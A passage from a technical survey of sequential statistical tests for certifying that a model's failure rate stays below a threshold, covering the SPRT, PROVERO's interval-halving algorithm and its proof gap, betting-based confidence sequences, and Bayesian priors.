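The SPRT stops with probability one. In Case A, 924 ones in a row would move the total from one bound to the other, so a streak of that length would end the test whatever the current total. The chance of such a streak is the same in every block of 924 queries, so an endless run is certain to contain such a streak eventually. At a rate of 0.1 the chance per block is 1 in 10⁹²⁴, so the proof is not useful for estimating how long a tester may have to wait.

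At p = 0.1005 in Case A, one run in a hundred takes more than about 7.5 million queries, nearly four times as many as the fixed-sample test. At 70.9 milliseconds per query, the speed of the large image classifier in the PROVERO paper, 7.5 million queries take about six days.

Most testers therefore set a maximum number of samples, which makes the test *truncated*. If unfinished runs end as "undecided", neither kind of wrong verdict can become more likely, because truncation only removes verdicts. But it also removes correct verdicts, so the probability of a correct verdict may fall below 1 − δ. If the tester forces a verdict instead, some unfinished runs will end with the wrong one, and the error rates can rise above their limits.

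Two worked examples for the statistics language R show the first effect. One, from the R package archive CRAN, is a trial design that allows analysis only between the 10th and 25th patient. Its false alarm rate falls below 5%, against a target of at least 8%. *Binomial SPRT* tabulates the results of another design by true rate. At a true rate of 2%, 96% of runs end with a verdict of "low". At 8%, 29% end with "low", 29% with "high", and the other 42% without a verdict.

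A tester who wants both a maximum number of queries and the full guarantee can split δ between two tests. The tester runs the SPRT with the safe bounds and δ/2 for each error. If it has not stopped by the sample size of a fixed-sample test that uses the other δ/2, the tester uses the fixed-sample test's verdict. A wrong verdict requires at least one of the two tests to err, which has probability at most δ. In Case A, this design never exceeds 2.4 million queries and needs about 2,400 on average at p = 0.3. In Case B, the maximum is about 12,900, and a model with no failures passes after 5,296 queries instead of 4,593.

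### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking, which applies acceptance sampling to simulated systems, also adopted the SPRT. A simulated run corresponds to a query to a model, so the same mathematics applies. In *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, Younes and Simmons (2006) used hypothesis tests because numerical methods scale poorly as systems grow.

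Legay and Delahaye report that, with some exceptions, the SPRT is faster than a fixed-sample test in this area. They compare two early tools, Ymer and Vesta. Vesta's developers chose a variant of the fixed-sample test because runs are easier to spread over many processors when their number is known beforehand. Experiments suggested that Ymer was faster and gave fewer wrong verdicts. Later tools offer the SPRT as one option among several. PRISM, a widely used model checker, restricts it to questions with a threshold, and *SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) provides it alongside Bayes factor tests.

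In this literature, as in Legay and Delahaye, a "black-box system" is one known only from a set of recorded runs, which is a narrower meaning than a model behind an interface. An SPRT's error rates aren't guaranteed for such a system, because the test may use up the recorded runs before it reaches a decision. The same problem arises with a safety benchmark that has a fixed list of prompts.

Tools don't always use a sound method, even when one is available. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the default methods that current tools use to estimate a probability. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that support this option use a method with a proved error rate. When the user fixes the precision and the tool decides when to stop, only two of ten do.

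The usual fault is that the tool recalculates a confidence interval after every run and stops when it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the estimate, so the tool tends to stop when chance has pushed the estimate towards 0 or 1. Exact Clopper–Pearson intervals don't fix this, because each is valid only if the number of runs doesn't depend on the results. Budde and colleagues calculated that, for some true probabilities, the intervals contain the true value less often than the stated 90%.

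Their survey concerns estimation, but they consider the SPRT sound for threshold questions as long as the user counts the margin as part of the permitted error. Their tool, MODES, now chooses sound methods by default and offers the SPRT as an option.

### SOCRATES

*SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) applies the test to neural networks. It is an open-source platform that accepts several kinds of network and lets the user specify a property, for example that small changes to an image leave its label the same. The testing engine draws random inputs, discards any outside the region the property covers, updates Λ, and compares it with Wald's approximate bounds. A second engine uses optimisation to search for an input that breaks the property.

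In one example, the user asks whether a network for avoiding aircraft collisions satisfies a property on at least 95% of inputs, allowing 0.5 percentage points of slack on either side and a 5% chance of each kind of error. The test therefore compares failure rates of 4.5% and 5.5%. It accepted the network after 300 samples, which is exactly where it stops after one violation. With no violations, it would have stopped at 280. The search engine also found a violating input in under a second. Pham and colleagues rightly say that acceptance does not verify the property, but they describe the accepted hypothesis as satisfaction on at least 95.5% of inputs. The error proof supports a weaker conclusion, because it limits wrong acceptances only for networks that satisfy the property on at most 94.5% of inputs.

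They then ran both engines on 2,494 tasks:

| Required share of inputs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,368 | 126 |
| 95% | 2,341 | 153 |
| 99% | 2,280 | 214 |

Each set took less than 45 minutes. The search engine found violations in about 1,000 tasks and none in the other 1,492. Since 2,280 tasks passed at the 99% level, at least 788 of them had a known counterexample. A task can both pass and have a counterexample because violating inputs can exist and still be rare.

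The 5% error limits apply to each task separately, so they permit about 125 wrong verdicts in each set of 2,494. The actual number is probably much smaller, because errors are most likely at the edges of the margin and the test gave the same verdict at all three levels for most of these networks.

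## Proofs for tests on shrinking intervals: the PROVERO algorithm

An SPRT that compares the threshold with a much higher rate is quick, but only its fail verdicts keep their guarantee. PROVERO, the algorithm of Baluta and colleagues, uses comparisons of this kind and acts on only one of the two results each can give. It starts with a wide interval on each side of the threshold, so a small sample is enough to tell the two ends apart. If neither comparison gives a result it can act on, it halves the intervals and compares again. If these comparisons never give a verdict, it runs a full-size test across the margin.

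### The basic test

Each comparison is a fixed-sample test, called Tester in the pseudocode. It takes two rates, θ₁ and θ₂, with θ₁ the lower, and an error probability δ. It makes

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² · ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

queries and compares the observed share of ones with the cut-off

t = θ₁ + (θ₂ − θ₁) · √(3θ₁) / (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))

A share at or below t gives the answer "yes, the rate is low", and a higher share gives "no".

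Both formulas come from a pair of Chernoff bounds. Let h₁ be the distance from θ₁ up to the cut-off, and h₂ the distance from the cut-off up to θ₂. A model with rate θ₁ produces a share above the cut-off with probability at most exp(−Nh₁²/(3θ₁)), and a model with rate θ₂ produces a share below it with probability at most exp(−Nh₂²/(2θ₂)). Both bounds are at most δ when N is at least 3θ₁ ln(1/δ)/h₁² and at least 2θ₂ ln(1/δ)/h₂². Raising the cut-off lowers the first minimum and raises the second, so the smallest N that meets both is found where they are equal. Solving for that point gives the formulas above.

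A "yes" is evidence against rates above θ₂, and a "no" is evidence against rates at or below θ₁. If the true rate p lies between θ₁ and θ₂, the test can return either answer, and neither counts as an error. Baluta and colleagues sometimes describe a "no" as proof that p is above θ₂, but the guarantee doesn't support that stronger claim, and the algorithm doesn't depend on it.

### The full algorithm

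PROVERO applies the basic test to a sequence of intervals:

1. Test the interval from 0 to θ, a *proving interval*. If the answer is "yes", stop and pass the model.
2. Test the interval from θ + η to 1, a *refuting interval*. If the answer is "no", stop and fail the model.
3. Halve both intervals, keeping the ends at θ and θ + η fixed, and repeat. Skip any interval that is no wider than η.
4. When both intervals have shrunk to η, test the interval from θ to θ + η and return its answer as the verdict.

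The algorithm discards a "no" on a proving interval and a "yes" on a refuting one. For example, a model with p = 0.08 should pass, but it would probably get a "no" on the interval from 0 to 0.1.

Early verdicts are slightly stronger than the user asked for. An early pass is evidence against every rate above θ, and an early fail is evidence against every rate up to θ + η. Only the final test relies on the margin η.

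Each test gets an equal part of the error probability, δ/n, where

n = 3 + max(0, log(θ/η)) + max(0, log((1 − θ − η)/η))

The logarithms count halvings, so they should be to base 2, although the pseudocode doesn't specify a base. In Case A, n is 19.5 and the algorithm can run at most 18 tests. In Case B, n is 13.0 and it can run at most 11.

### The soundness proof

A model with p ≤ θ can fail only if a refuting test or the final test returns "no". In each of those tests the true rate is at or below θ₁, so a "no" is an error by the basic test and has probability at most δ/n. Similarly, a model with p > θ + η can pass only if a proving test or the final test returns "yes" when the true rate is above θ₂. Every wrong verdict therefore requires an error in at least one basic test.

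The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). Baluta and colleagues use at most n tests, each erring with probability at most δ/n, so the probability that at least one test errs is at most δ.

This is the crude correction for repeated looks at the data. It works because θ and η fix the whole list of intervals before the first query, and the results determine only how far down the list a run goes. The correction is larger than necessary because the sum counts errors from both proving and refuting tests, although only a refuting test can give a good model a wrong verdict and only a proving test can give a bad model one.

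### Case A

The table below shows the first six tests with δ/n = 0.000514. The last column gives the chance, for the Case A model with p = 0.3, that each test ends the run if the run reaches it.

| Test | Interval | Queries | Result that ends the run | Chance at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 152 | pass on 0 events | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.101 to 1 | 37 | fail on 14 or more | 19% |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,110 | pass on 154 or fewer | almost 0 |
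| 4 | 0.101 to 0.5505 | 96 | fail on 25 or more | 83% |
| 5 | 0.075 to 0.1 | 10,291 | pass on 904 or fewer | almost 0 |
| 6 | 0.101 to 0.32575 | 277 | fail on 54 or more | over 99.9% |

The run stops after 189 queries about 19% of the time, after 2,395 about 67% of the time, and after 12,963 nearly all the rest of the time. The average is about 3,400 queries. The fourth test usually ends the run even though 0.3 lies inside its interval. Its "no" correctly rules out rates up to 0.101, but concluding that the rate is above 0.5505 would be wrong.

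Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 queries for this example. The pseudocode never stops at that number, and it isn't the average either. They illustrate the example with intervals from 0.03 to 0.06 and from 0.15 to 0.25, which the halving rule never produces. Those two tests would take about 3,010 queries at δ = 0.01. The source of the 4,246 is unclear, though it is the right order of magnitude.

The typical run uses 2,262 of its 2,395 queries on proving tests that this model has almost no chance of passing, and the other 133 on refuting tests. The algorithm can't use earlier results to decide which kind of test to concentrate on, because it discards the results of tests that don't end the run. A tester who looked at the first 152 results would see about 46 events and could guess that the proving tests were a waste of queries.

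The number of queries depends heavily on how far the true rate is from the threshold:

| True rate | Usual verdict | Most common stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | 152 |
| 0.05 | pass | 2,299 |
| 0.09 | pass | about 57,600 |
| 0.1 (θ) | pass | about 14.9 million |
| 0.11 | fail | about 4.1 million |
| 0.3 | fail | 2,395 |
| 1 | fail | 189 |

Halving an interval roughly quadruples the number of queries needed to test it, so the last few tests use most of the queries in a long run. A model at the threshold goes through seven proving tests (4.0 million queries altogether), ten refuting tests (3.3 million) and the final test (7.5 million). The total is more than seven times the 1.96 million queries of the exact fixed-sample test. Baluta and colleagues also give a general upper bound on the number of queries, but one of its terms is proportional to 1/θ² − 1/η², which is negative whenever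 η is smaller than θ. The two fractions appear to be swapped.

Models with rates of 0.09 and 0.11 are equally far from the threshold of 0.1, but the second takes about 70 times as many queries. The left interval starts at a width of 0.1 and the right one at 0.899, and the algorithm halves both together. By the time the right interval is narrow enough to detect a rate of 0.11, the left one is down to 0.0016, and testing it takes 3 million queries. Halving only the wider interval until the two were similar in width would avoid most of these queries.

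### Case B

In Case B, the first proving interval, from 0 to 0.0001, is narrower than the margin, so the algorithm skips it and never runs a proving test. Only the final test can pass a model. Before reaching it, the algorithm runs ten refuting tests, which take 53,557 queries. The final test takes another 29,564, for a total of 83,121.

Baluta and colleagues report exactly that number as the median over all images in their experiment with these settings. The match confirms that each test draws new samples and that the logarithms are to base 2, since natural logarithms would give a total of about 80,000. Because 83,121 is the largest number of queries the schedule allows, at least half of the images went through every test.

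The reported mean is 80,424 queries, with a standard deviation of 14,303. Those figures are consistent with a mixture in which about 3% of the images failed within the first few thousand queries and almost all the others used the maximum number. PROVERO therefore behaves much like a fixed-sample test on this task. It always uses the maximum of 83,121 queries on a model that never fails, while the exact fixed-sample test uses about 10,550 and the SPRT uses 4,593.

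In Case B, a run stops early only when the model fails far too often. A model with p = 0.1 has an 81% chance of failing the first test, after 16 queries. At p = 0.003, nearly three times θ + η, the run will probably last until the ninth or tenth refuting test, and the tenth ends at query 53,557. A tester who expects most models to be good gains almost nothing from the refuting tests but must still run them every time.

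The tester could avoid many of these queries without changing the proof. The union bound holds whether or not the tests are independent, so they could share queries. The tester would apply each basic test to the first N results of one long run, extending the run only when a test needed more results. The longest test in Case B takes 34,604 queries, so the tester would make at most that many in total.

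### A gap in the proof

The soundness proof relies on both Chernoff bounds in the basic test. The bound on shortfalls is correct. Mulzer (2018), in *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, proves it for deviations smaller than the true rate p, and an observed share can't fall short by more than p. However, the bound on excesses can fail for deviations larger than p.

A single query gives a counterexample. If the true rate is 0.0001, the query returns a 1 with probability 1 in 10,000. The observed share is then 1, which exceeds the true rate by more than 0.5. According to the formula, an excess of 0.5 or more has probability at most exp(−0.25/0.0003), or about 10⁻³⁶².

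Goemans and Orecchia (2014), in *Chernoff bounds, and some applications*, prove a version that is valid for every excess. For a true rate p and an excess of h, the probability is at most

exp(−Nh² / (2p + h))

When h is no larger than p, the denominator is at most 3p, which gives the formula in the PROVERO paper. When h is much larger than p, the denominator is close to h, and the exponent grows in proportion to h instead of h². Large excesses of rare events are therefore far more likely than the 3p formula implies.

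This matters when the interval is wide. In the first refuting test of Case B, θ₁ is 0.0011 and the cut-off is about 0.040, so the excess is about 35 times the rate. Ten of the eleven tests in Case B use the bound outside its valid range. The first two refuting tests in Case A do too, but it does no harm there. A model at the threshold of 0.1 produces 14 or more events in 37 queries less than once in 100,000 runs, well within that test's share of δ.

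The invalid bound doesn't show that the tests themselves are wrong, only that the proof fails. Exact binomial probabilities show what happens in Case B to a model at the threshold, where each test may wrongly fail it with probability at most 0.077%:

| Test | Queries | Events that fail the model | Chance of a false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 or more | 0.16% |
| 2 | 33 | 1 or more | 0.33% |
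| 3 | 68 | 2 or more | 0.002% |
| 4 | 144 | 3 or more | below 0.001% |
| 5 to 9 | 18,692 in total | from 4 to 30, depending on the test | below 0.001% each |
| 10 | 34,604 | 67 or more | below 0.001% |
| Final | 29,564 | 11 or more | 0.026% |

Tests 1 and 2 exceed their limit on the chance of a false fail, by factors of about two and four, because a single event among a few dozen queries is enough to fail the model. The other tests stay so far below their limits that the total chance of a false fail is about 0.52%. The overall 1% guarantee still holds in Case B, but not for the reason given in the proof.

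The soundness theorem, as stated, is false for θ = 0.001, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Baluta and colleagues also use these settings, for instance to measure how far an image can be disturbed before failures become too common. With these settings, the first refuting test takes 17 queries, and one event is enough to fail the model. A model exactly at the threshold has a 1.7% chance of at least one event in 17 queries, so this test alone exceeds the 1% limit. Over all the tests, the chance of a false fail is about 2.0%.

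The error has limited practical effect: it affects good models with rates near the threshold, and the chance of a false fail falls to about 0.9% at half the threshold. False passes, which are more serious than false fails in most safety applications, depend only on the bound for shortfalls, which is valid. In Case B, a model just above θ + η passes with a probability of about 4 in a million.

Replacing the faulty bound with the one from Goemans and Orecchia, and again choosing the cut-off that makes the two requirements equal, restores the proof for all values of θ and η. The first test in Case B grows from 16 queries to 27, and it then takes 8 events instead of 1 to fail the model. The whole schedule grows by only about 7%, to roughly 89,200 queries. A tester could instead calculate each sample size and cut-off from exact binomial tails, which would close the gap in the proof and also shorten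 the tests.

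## Proofs for tests that may stop at any time: confidence sequences and betting

A betting test keeps all its results in one running total, whereas PROVERO discards the results of every comparison that doesn't end the run. The tester can stop a betting test or continue it for any reason. In Case A, the betting test needs about 39 queries on average, compared with about 2,080 for the SPRT and 3,400 for PROVERO.

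### The game

Suppose the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each query, stakes part of it on the result being a 1. A winning stake comes back multiplied by 1/θ, or tenfold for θ = 0.1, and a losing stake is lost. These odds are fair if the model's true rate p is exactly θ. If p is at or below θ, the bets break even at best on average, so a large gain is evidence that p is higher. The tester fails the model when wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.01.

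In this example, θ = 0.1 and the tester makes six queries, staking a fifth of current wealth on each. A 0 multiplies wealth by 0.8, and a 1 multiplies it by 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.

| Query | Result | Stake | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.29 | 4.01 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 11.24 |

Three more 1s in a row would raise the wealth above 100, and the model would fail the test. If the true rate is 0.1, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the average is below 1.

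### Ville's inequality

The guarantee comes from a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. If wealth starts at 1, never goes negative and never grows on average from one round to the next, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

The proof uses a tester who stops betting as soon as wealth reaches 1/δ and keeps that wealth. Not betting is also a fair game, so this tester's average wealth after any number of queries N is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this tester has 1/δ or more after N queries is at most δ. The tester has that much exactly when wealth has reached 1/δ at some point in the first N queries. The bound δ is the same for every N, so it also holds for an endless run.

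The proof allows the tester to choose the stakes in any way, as long as each one depends only on earlier results, and it doesn't need independent queries. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes an opponent who sees every bet before picking the distribution of the next result. The proof still holds if the expected value of each result, given all earlier ones, equals the hypothesised value. For a threshold test, it is enough that the chance of a 1, given the earlier results, never rises above θ. A model with some memory of earlier queries could therefore meet the condition, although a fail would then show only that the chance exceeded θ at some point.

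Statisticians call a running total of this kind an *e-process*, which is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 at any stopping time, for every rate the hypothesis allows. Wald's likelihood ratio is an example when it compares θ with a higher rate p₁. It multiplies wealth by p₁/θ after a 1 and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − θ) after a 0, which is the same as staking a fixed share (p₁ − θ)/(1 − θ) of wealth on every query.

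### Betting for a pass

To pass a model, the tester must play a second game, against the hypothesis that p is at least some limit m. In this game the tester bets on 0s, and a winning stake is multiplied by 1/(1 − m). With a margin, m is θ + η, and the tester passes the model when wealth in this game reaches 1/δ.

Both games use the same queries, and each can use the full δ because only one of the two verdicts can be wrong for any given model.

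### How much to stake

A tester who knew the true rate p would stake the share of wealth that makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest, a rule known as the *Kelly criterion*. The best share to stake on a fail is (p − θ)/(1 − θ), which in Case A is 0.2/0.9, or 22% of wealth. The logarithm then grows by 0.154 per query on average, so it takes a little over 30 queries to reach ln 100 = 4.605. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use the same estimate, ln(1/δ) divided by the growth rate, to decide which answers people should label after a developer updates a model.

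The SPRT of 0.1 against 0.101 is equivalent to staking 0.11% of wealth on each query. That stake is right for a model whose rate is 0.101 but far too small for one whose rate is 0.3, where the logarithm of wealth grows by only 0.0022 per query, about a seventieth of the best possible growth rate. A stake can also be too large. If a tester stakes more than about 53% in Case A, their wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run, even though the odds are favourable.

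### When the true rate is unknown

The tester doesn't know p, so can't calculate the best stake. One solution is to divide the starting wealth evenly among all possible stakes, from nothing to everything, and let each portion play its own stake throughout. An average of fair games is a fair game, so Ville's inequality still applies. After k ones in n queries with θ = 0.1, total wealth is

W = ∫₀¹ (1 + 9f)ᵏ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ df

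where f is the share staked. Portions with poor stakes wither, and the total comes to depend on the good ones. The tester can work out the stopping points beforehand:

| Ones so far | Fail if the latest one comes by query |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 12 | 39 |
| 15 | 55 |
| 20 | 84 |

At p = 0.3, the test takes about 39 queries on average, calculated by following the probabilities from one stopping point to the next. Half of all runs end by about query 33, and roughly nine in ten end by query 75. If the model fails on every input, the test stops after 3 queries, while the SPRT of 0.1 against 0.101 takes 462.

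Not knowing the rate therefore adds only six or seven queries in Case A. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, averaging over bets lowers the logarithm of wealth after n queries by at most ln(n + 1) + 1 compared with the best single bet in hindsight. After 39 queries that limit is 4.7, while the actual loss is about 1.6 when 30% of results are 1s.

The other solution is to learn the stake from the results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas multiply wealth by 1 + λ(X − θ), where X is the result and λ is the staked share divided by θ. For query t they recommend

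λ = √(2 ln(2/δ) / (v · t · ln(t + 1)))

where v is an estimate of the variance from earlier results, with a starting value of 1/4. They also cap the stake at half or three quarters of wealth. By a rough calculation, this rule takes about 50 queries in Case A. It stakes too much at first, and later too little, because they designed it to keep narrowing an interval around p and not to refute one threshold as fast as possible.

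Betting has a price close to the threshold. The figures for the betting test below use the even spread of stakes in both games, with the pass game set against 0.101:

| Procedure | Queries at p = 0.3 | Queries at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting, stakes spread evenly | 39 | about 1.7 million |
| SPRT, 0.1 against 0.101 | 2,080 | 815,000 |
| PROVERO | 3,400 | about 14.9 million |
| Exact fixed sample | 1.96 million | 1.96 million |

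The SPRT is about twice as fast as the betting test for a model at the threshold, because its fixed stake is the right one there. A tester should use the betting test if they expect most models to be well clear of the threshold, and the SPRT if they expect many to be close to it.

### Case B

In Case B the tester wants a pass, so the second game matters. The boldest strategy is to stake everything on 0 every time. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bet to check whether training a model on debate transcripts has made it less reliable on other questions. Each clean query multiplies wealth by 1/(1 − m), so a pass takes as many clean queries as in the clean-sheet test, which is 4,185 for m = 0.0011. The tester can therefore check the result after every query without needing extra queries. But the first failure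 reduces wealth to zero, and it stays there however many clean queries follow.

A more cautious tester keeps something in reserve, at a modest cost:

| Bets against a rate of 0.0011 or more | Clean queries to pass | Queries to pass after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on 0 | 4,185 | never passes |
| Best stake for a model at θ | 4,603 | about 7,000 |
| Half the wealth on each of those two | about 4,360 | about 7,700 |
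| Stakes spread evenly | about 5,900 | about 8,200 |

The third row looks best for most testers. It lengthens the shortest possible run by about 4%, but a single failure no longer rules out a pass.

All these passes show only that p is below 0.0011, eleven times the threshold θ. To show that p is below θ itself, the tester sets m = 0.0001 and needs 46,050 queries without a failure. Only a model that almost never fails is likely to manage this. A model that fails at half the threshold rate has only a 10% chance of passing, as in any test at this level that allows no failures. If the tester instead uses the best stake for that model's failure rate, the model can still pass after some failures, but it needs about 300,000 queries on average.

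### Confidence sequences

A tester can play a separate game against every possible rate at once, using the same queries. After n queries, the rates that remain plausible are those whose games have not yet reached a wealth of 1/δ. For suitable bets they form an interval from a lower limit Lₙ to an upper limit Uₙ. The series of intervals is a *confidence sequence*, which means that

P(Lₙ ≤ p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

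*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points to the position of "for every n", inside the probability statement. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds only for each n separately.

The confidence sequence excludes the true p at some time only if the wealth in the game against p reaches 1/δ. That game is fair, so by Ville's inequality this happens with probability at most δ.

To turn a confidence sequence into a threshold test, the tester stops when the interval no longer contains θ. The model fails if the whole interval lies above θ and passes if it lies below. The tester also gets a range for p, which the SPRT doesn't provide, and a reader with another threshold can apply it to the same interval. The tester may also decide to run more queries after seeing the results.

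Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that needs no games. For results of 0 or 1, where their general radius halves, the interval is the observed share plus or minus

0.85 · √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n)

The proof divides the run into stretches, each twice as long as the last. Each stretch gets its own straight-line boundary and a share of δ, and the shares shrink quickly enough to add up to no more than δ. The term ln ln(2n) accounts for checking the results indefinitely, and it grows very slowly, from 1.7 at 100 queries to 2.7 at a million.

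A one-sided version, with 5.2 in place of 10.4, is enough for each verdict of a threshold test. In Case A, a run with 30% ones then takes about 112 queries to fail the model. In Case B, the formula needs about 4.3 million clean queries to pass a model against a threshold of 0.0011, a thousand times as many as the boldest bet needs. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the formula allows for the largest possible variance. Howard and colleagues recommend it only where a simple formula is vital, and they prefer mixtures of bets, including one designed for 0-or-1 data. With a well-chosen mixture for bell-curve data, the intervals stay less than twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample ones over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

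No boundary is tightest at every sample size. Narrowing one at 100 queries widens it at 100,000, so the tester has to guess roughly how long the run will last. A poor guess widens the boundary only modestly. For one common boundary at the 5% level, Howard and colleagues calculate that a guess that is off by a factor of 100 raises the boundary from 3.0 to 3.6 standard deviations.

If p is constant, the tester can also keep only the rates that every interval so far has contained. This range is never wider than the latest interval and has the same guarantee. If it becomes empty, Howard and colleagues regard a drifting rate as the likely explanation. A tester of a commercial model then has reason to suspect that the provider has changed something.

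Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also cover draws without replacement from a fixed list, such as a safety benchmark. The fair odds then change after every draw. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and the hypothesis is that the model fails on at most 100 of them. If 20 of the first 50 draws are failures, then under the hypothesis at most 80 failures remain among the other 950 prompts, so the fair odds for the next draw are based on a failure rate of 8.4%. The test's conclusion applies only to those 1,000 prompts. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) also builds betting intervals for benchmark accuracy, but it uses methods that pick the next question adaptively, and these sometimes did worse than picking at random.

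### What the tester gives up

A test that stops when the interval excludes θ needs no margin, so every verdict compares p with θ itself, but the test may never stop. If p equals θ, the interval never excludes θ, with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is close to θ but not equal to it, the test eventually stops, but halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of queries. No test can both always stop and do without a margin.

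With a margin, the two games are set against the rates θ and θ + η. Any true rate is above θ or below θ + η, so the tester's wealth grows in at least one game, and a tester who spreads the stakes will reach a verdict with probability 1.

Every tester has a limited budget, so a test without a margin needs a third verdict, "undecided", for when the budget runs out. As with a truncated SPRT, adding this verdict doesn't weaken the error guarantee. With θ = 0.1, evenly spread stakes and a limit of 10,000 queries, most models with rates between about 0.089 and 0.113 would end as undecided. The budget therefore creates a kind of margin, but the tester has to calculate its width, and models inside it are usually left undecided instead of getting an arbitrary verdict.

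### Checking a published boundary

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies this kind of test to a single prompt. The method samples answers from a language model until an interval for the rate of invalid answers lies on one side of a limit, or until the budget runs out. The verdicts are "feasible", "infeasible" and "undecided". The interval is the observed share plus or minus

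√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

and the paper states that it contains the true rate for every n at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

The *law of the iterated logarithm* is a check on such claims because it describes how far a random total strays in the long run. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (Balsubramani, 2026) states it for the number of heads minus tails. For a fair coin, it means the distance between the share of heads and 1/2 comes close to √(ln ln n / (2n)) infinitely often, so a boundary that shrinks faster than this must fail.

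The printed radius can be rewritten as √((ln ln(2n) + c) / (2n)), where c = ln(2/(δ ln 2)) doesn't depend on n. Its leading term matches the law exactly, so the law alone doesn't settle the question at p = 1/2. A finer result does, the Erdős–Kolmogorov integral test, which Balsubramani also uses. Write the radius as √(h(n)/(2n)). The share strays outside it infinitely often, with probability 1, if the integral of

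√h(n) · exp(−h(n)) / n

is infinite, and only finitely often if it is finite. Here exp(−h(n)) equals δ/(2 log₂(2n)). Since h(n) is greater than 1, the integral is at least a constant times the integral of 1/(n ln(2n)), which grows like ln ln n and has no limit. The integral is therefore infinite.

So the claim is false at p = 1/2, where the interval is certain to miss the true rate at some point, however small δ is. If the limit were also 1/2 and there were no budget, the procedure would always reach a verdict eventually, and by symmetry about half of those verdicts would be a wrong "infeasible". For the claim to hold at every n, the radius would need an extra term inside the square root that grows slightly faster than (3/2) ln ln ln n, but the printed radius has only a constant there. At other true rates the fluctuations are smaller by a constant factor, so the law neither refutes nor proves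 the claim there.

The failure becomes fully visible only in astronomically long runs. The experiments stop after 40 samples and use δ = 0.05. Summing the binomial probabilities at p = 1/2 shows that the printed interval has less than a 1% chance of missing the true rate within 40 samples. A tester who wants a proof for every n can use the radius from Howard and colleagues, which at 40 samples is 0.31 instead of 0.26.

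The reported results are also inconsistent with the printed rule. With a limit of 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the rule can't return "feasible" before the 17th sample, even if every answer is valid, because the radius is above 0.4 until then. Yet Mohandas reports that all the easy prompts came out feasible after an average of 9.3 samples. The rule can't return "infeasible" before the 7th sample either, but the hard prompts, all found infeasible, took 6.1 on average. The experiments must have used a narrower interval than the printed one, and the paper's theorem doesn't cover their verdicts.

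## Tests that report how probable it is that the threshold is exceeded

A *Bayesian* test gives the probability that the model being tested exceeds the threshold. The tests so far limit how often a tester would err over many runs, but they don't give this probability. To use a Bayesian test, the tester must supply a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the true rate p before the first query.

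### From prior to verdict

For yes-or-no results, the usual prior is a *Beta distribution*, whose density at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The tester chooses a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Setting a = b = 0.5 gives the *Jeffreys prior*, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. After k events in n queries, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The result, called the *posterior*, is a Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The tester passes the model once the posterior probability that p exceeds the limit is low enough, say 1%, and fails it once that probability is high enough, say 99%.

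In Case B, suppose the tester wants to rule out rates above 0.0011 and sees no events:

| Prior | Probability that p exceeds 0.0011 before testing | After 1,000 clean queries | Clean queries needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.9% | 33% | 4,184 |
| Jeffreys | 97.9% | 14% | about 3,014 |

Statisticians use both priors to express near-ignorance, yet one tester needs 1,170 fewer queries than the other to pass the model. A confident prior has a much larger effect. With a = 1 and b = 9,999, the prior mean is 0.0001 and the prior probability of a rate above 0.0011 is under 0.002%, so the tester would pass the model without querying it.

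The uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the clean-sheet test, which needs 4,185 queries. In general, after k events in n queries, the posterior probability that p exceeds a limit m equals the probability of k or fewer events in n + 1 queries at rate m. At a fixed sample size, the Bayesian bound under a uniform prior is therefore the Clopper–Pearson bound calculated with one extra query.

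However, under the uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds 0.0011 starts at 99.9%, so a tester who fails models when this probability reaches 99% would fail every model before testing it.

### The Bayes factor test

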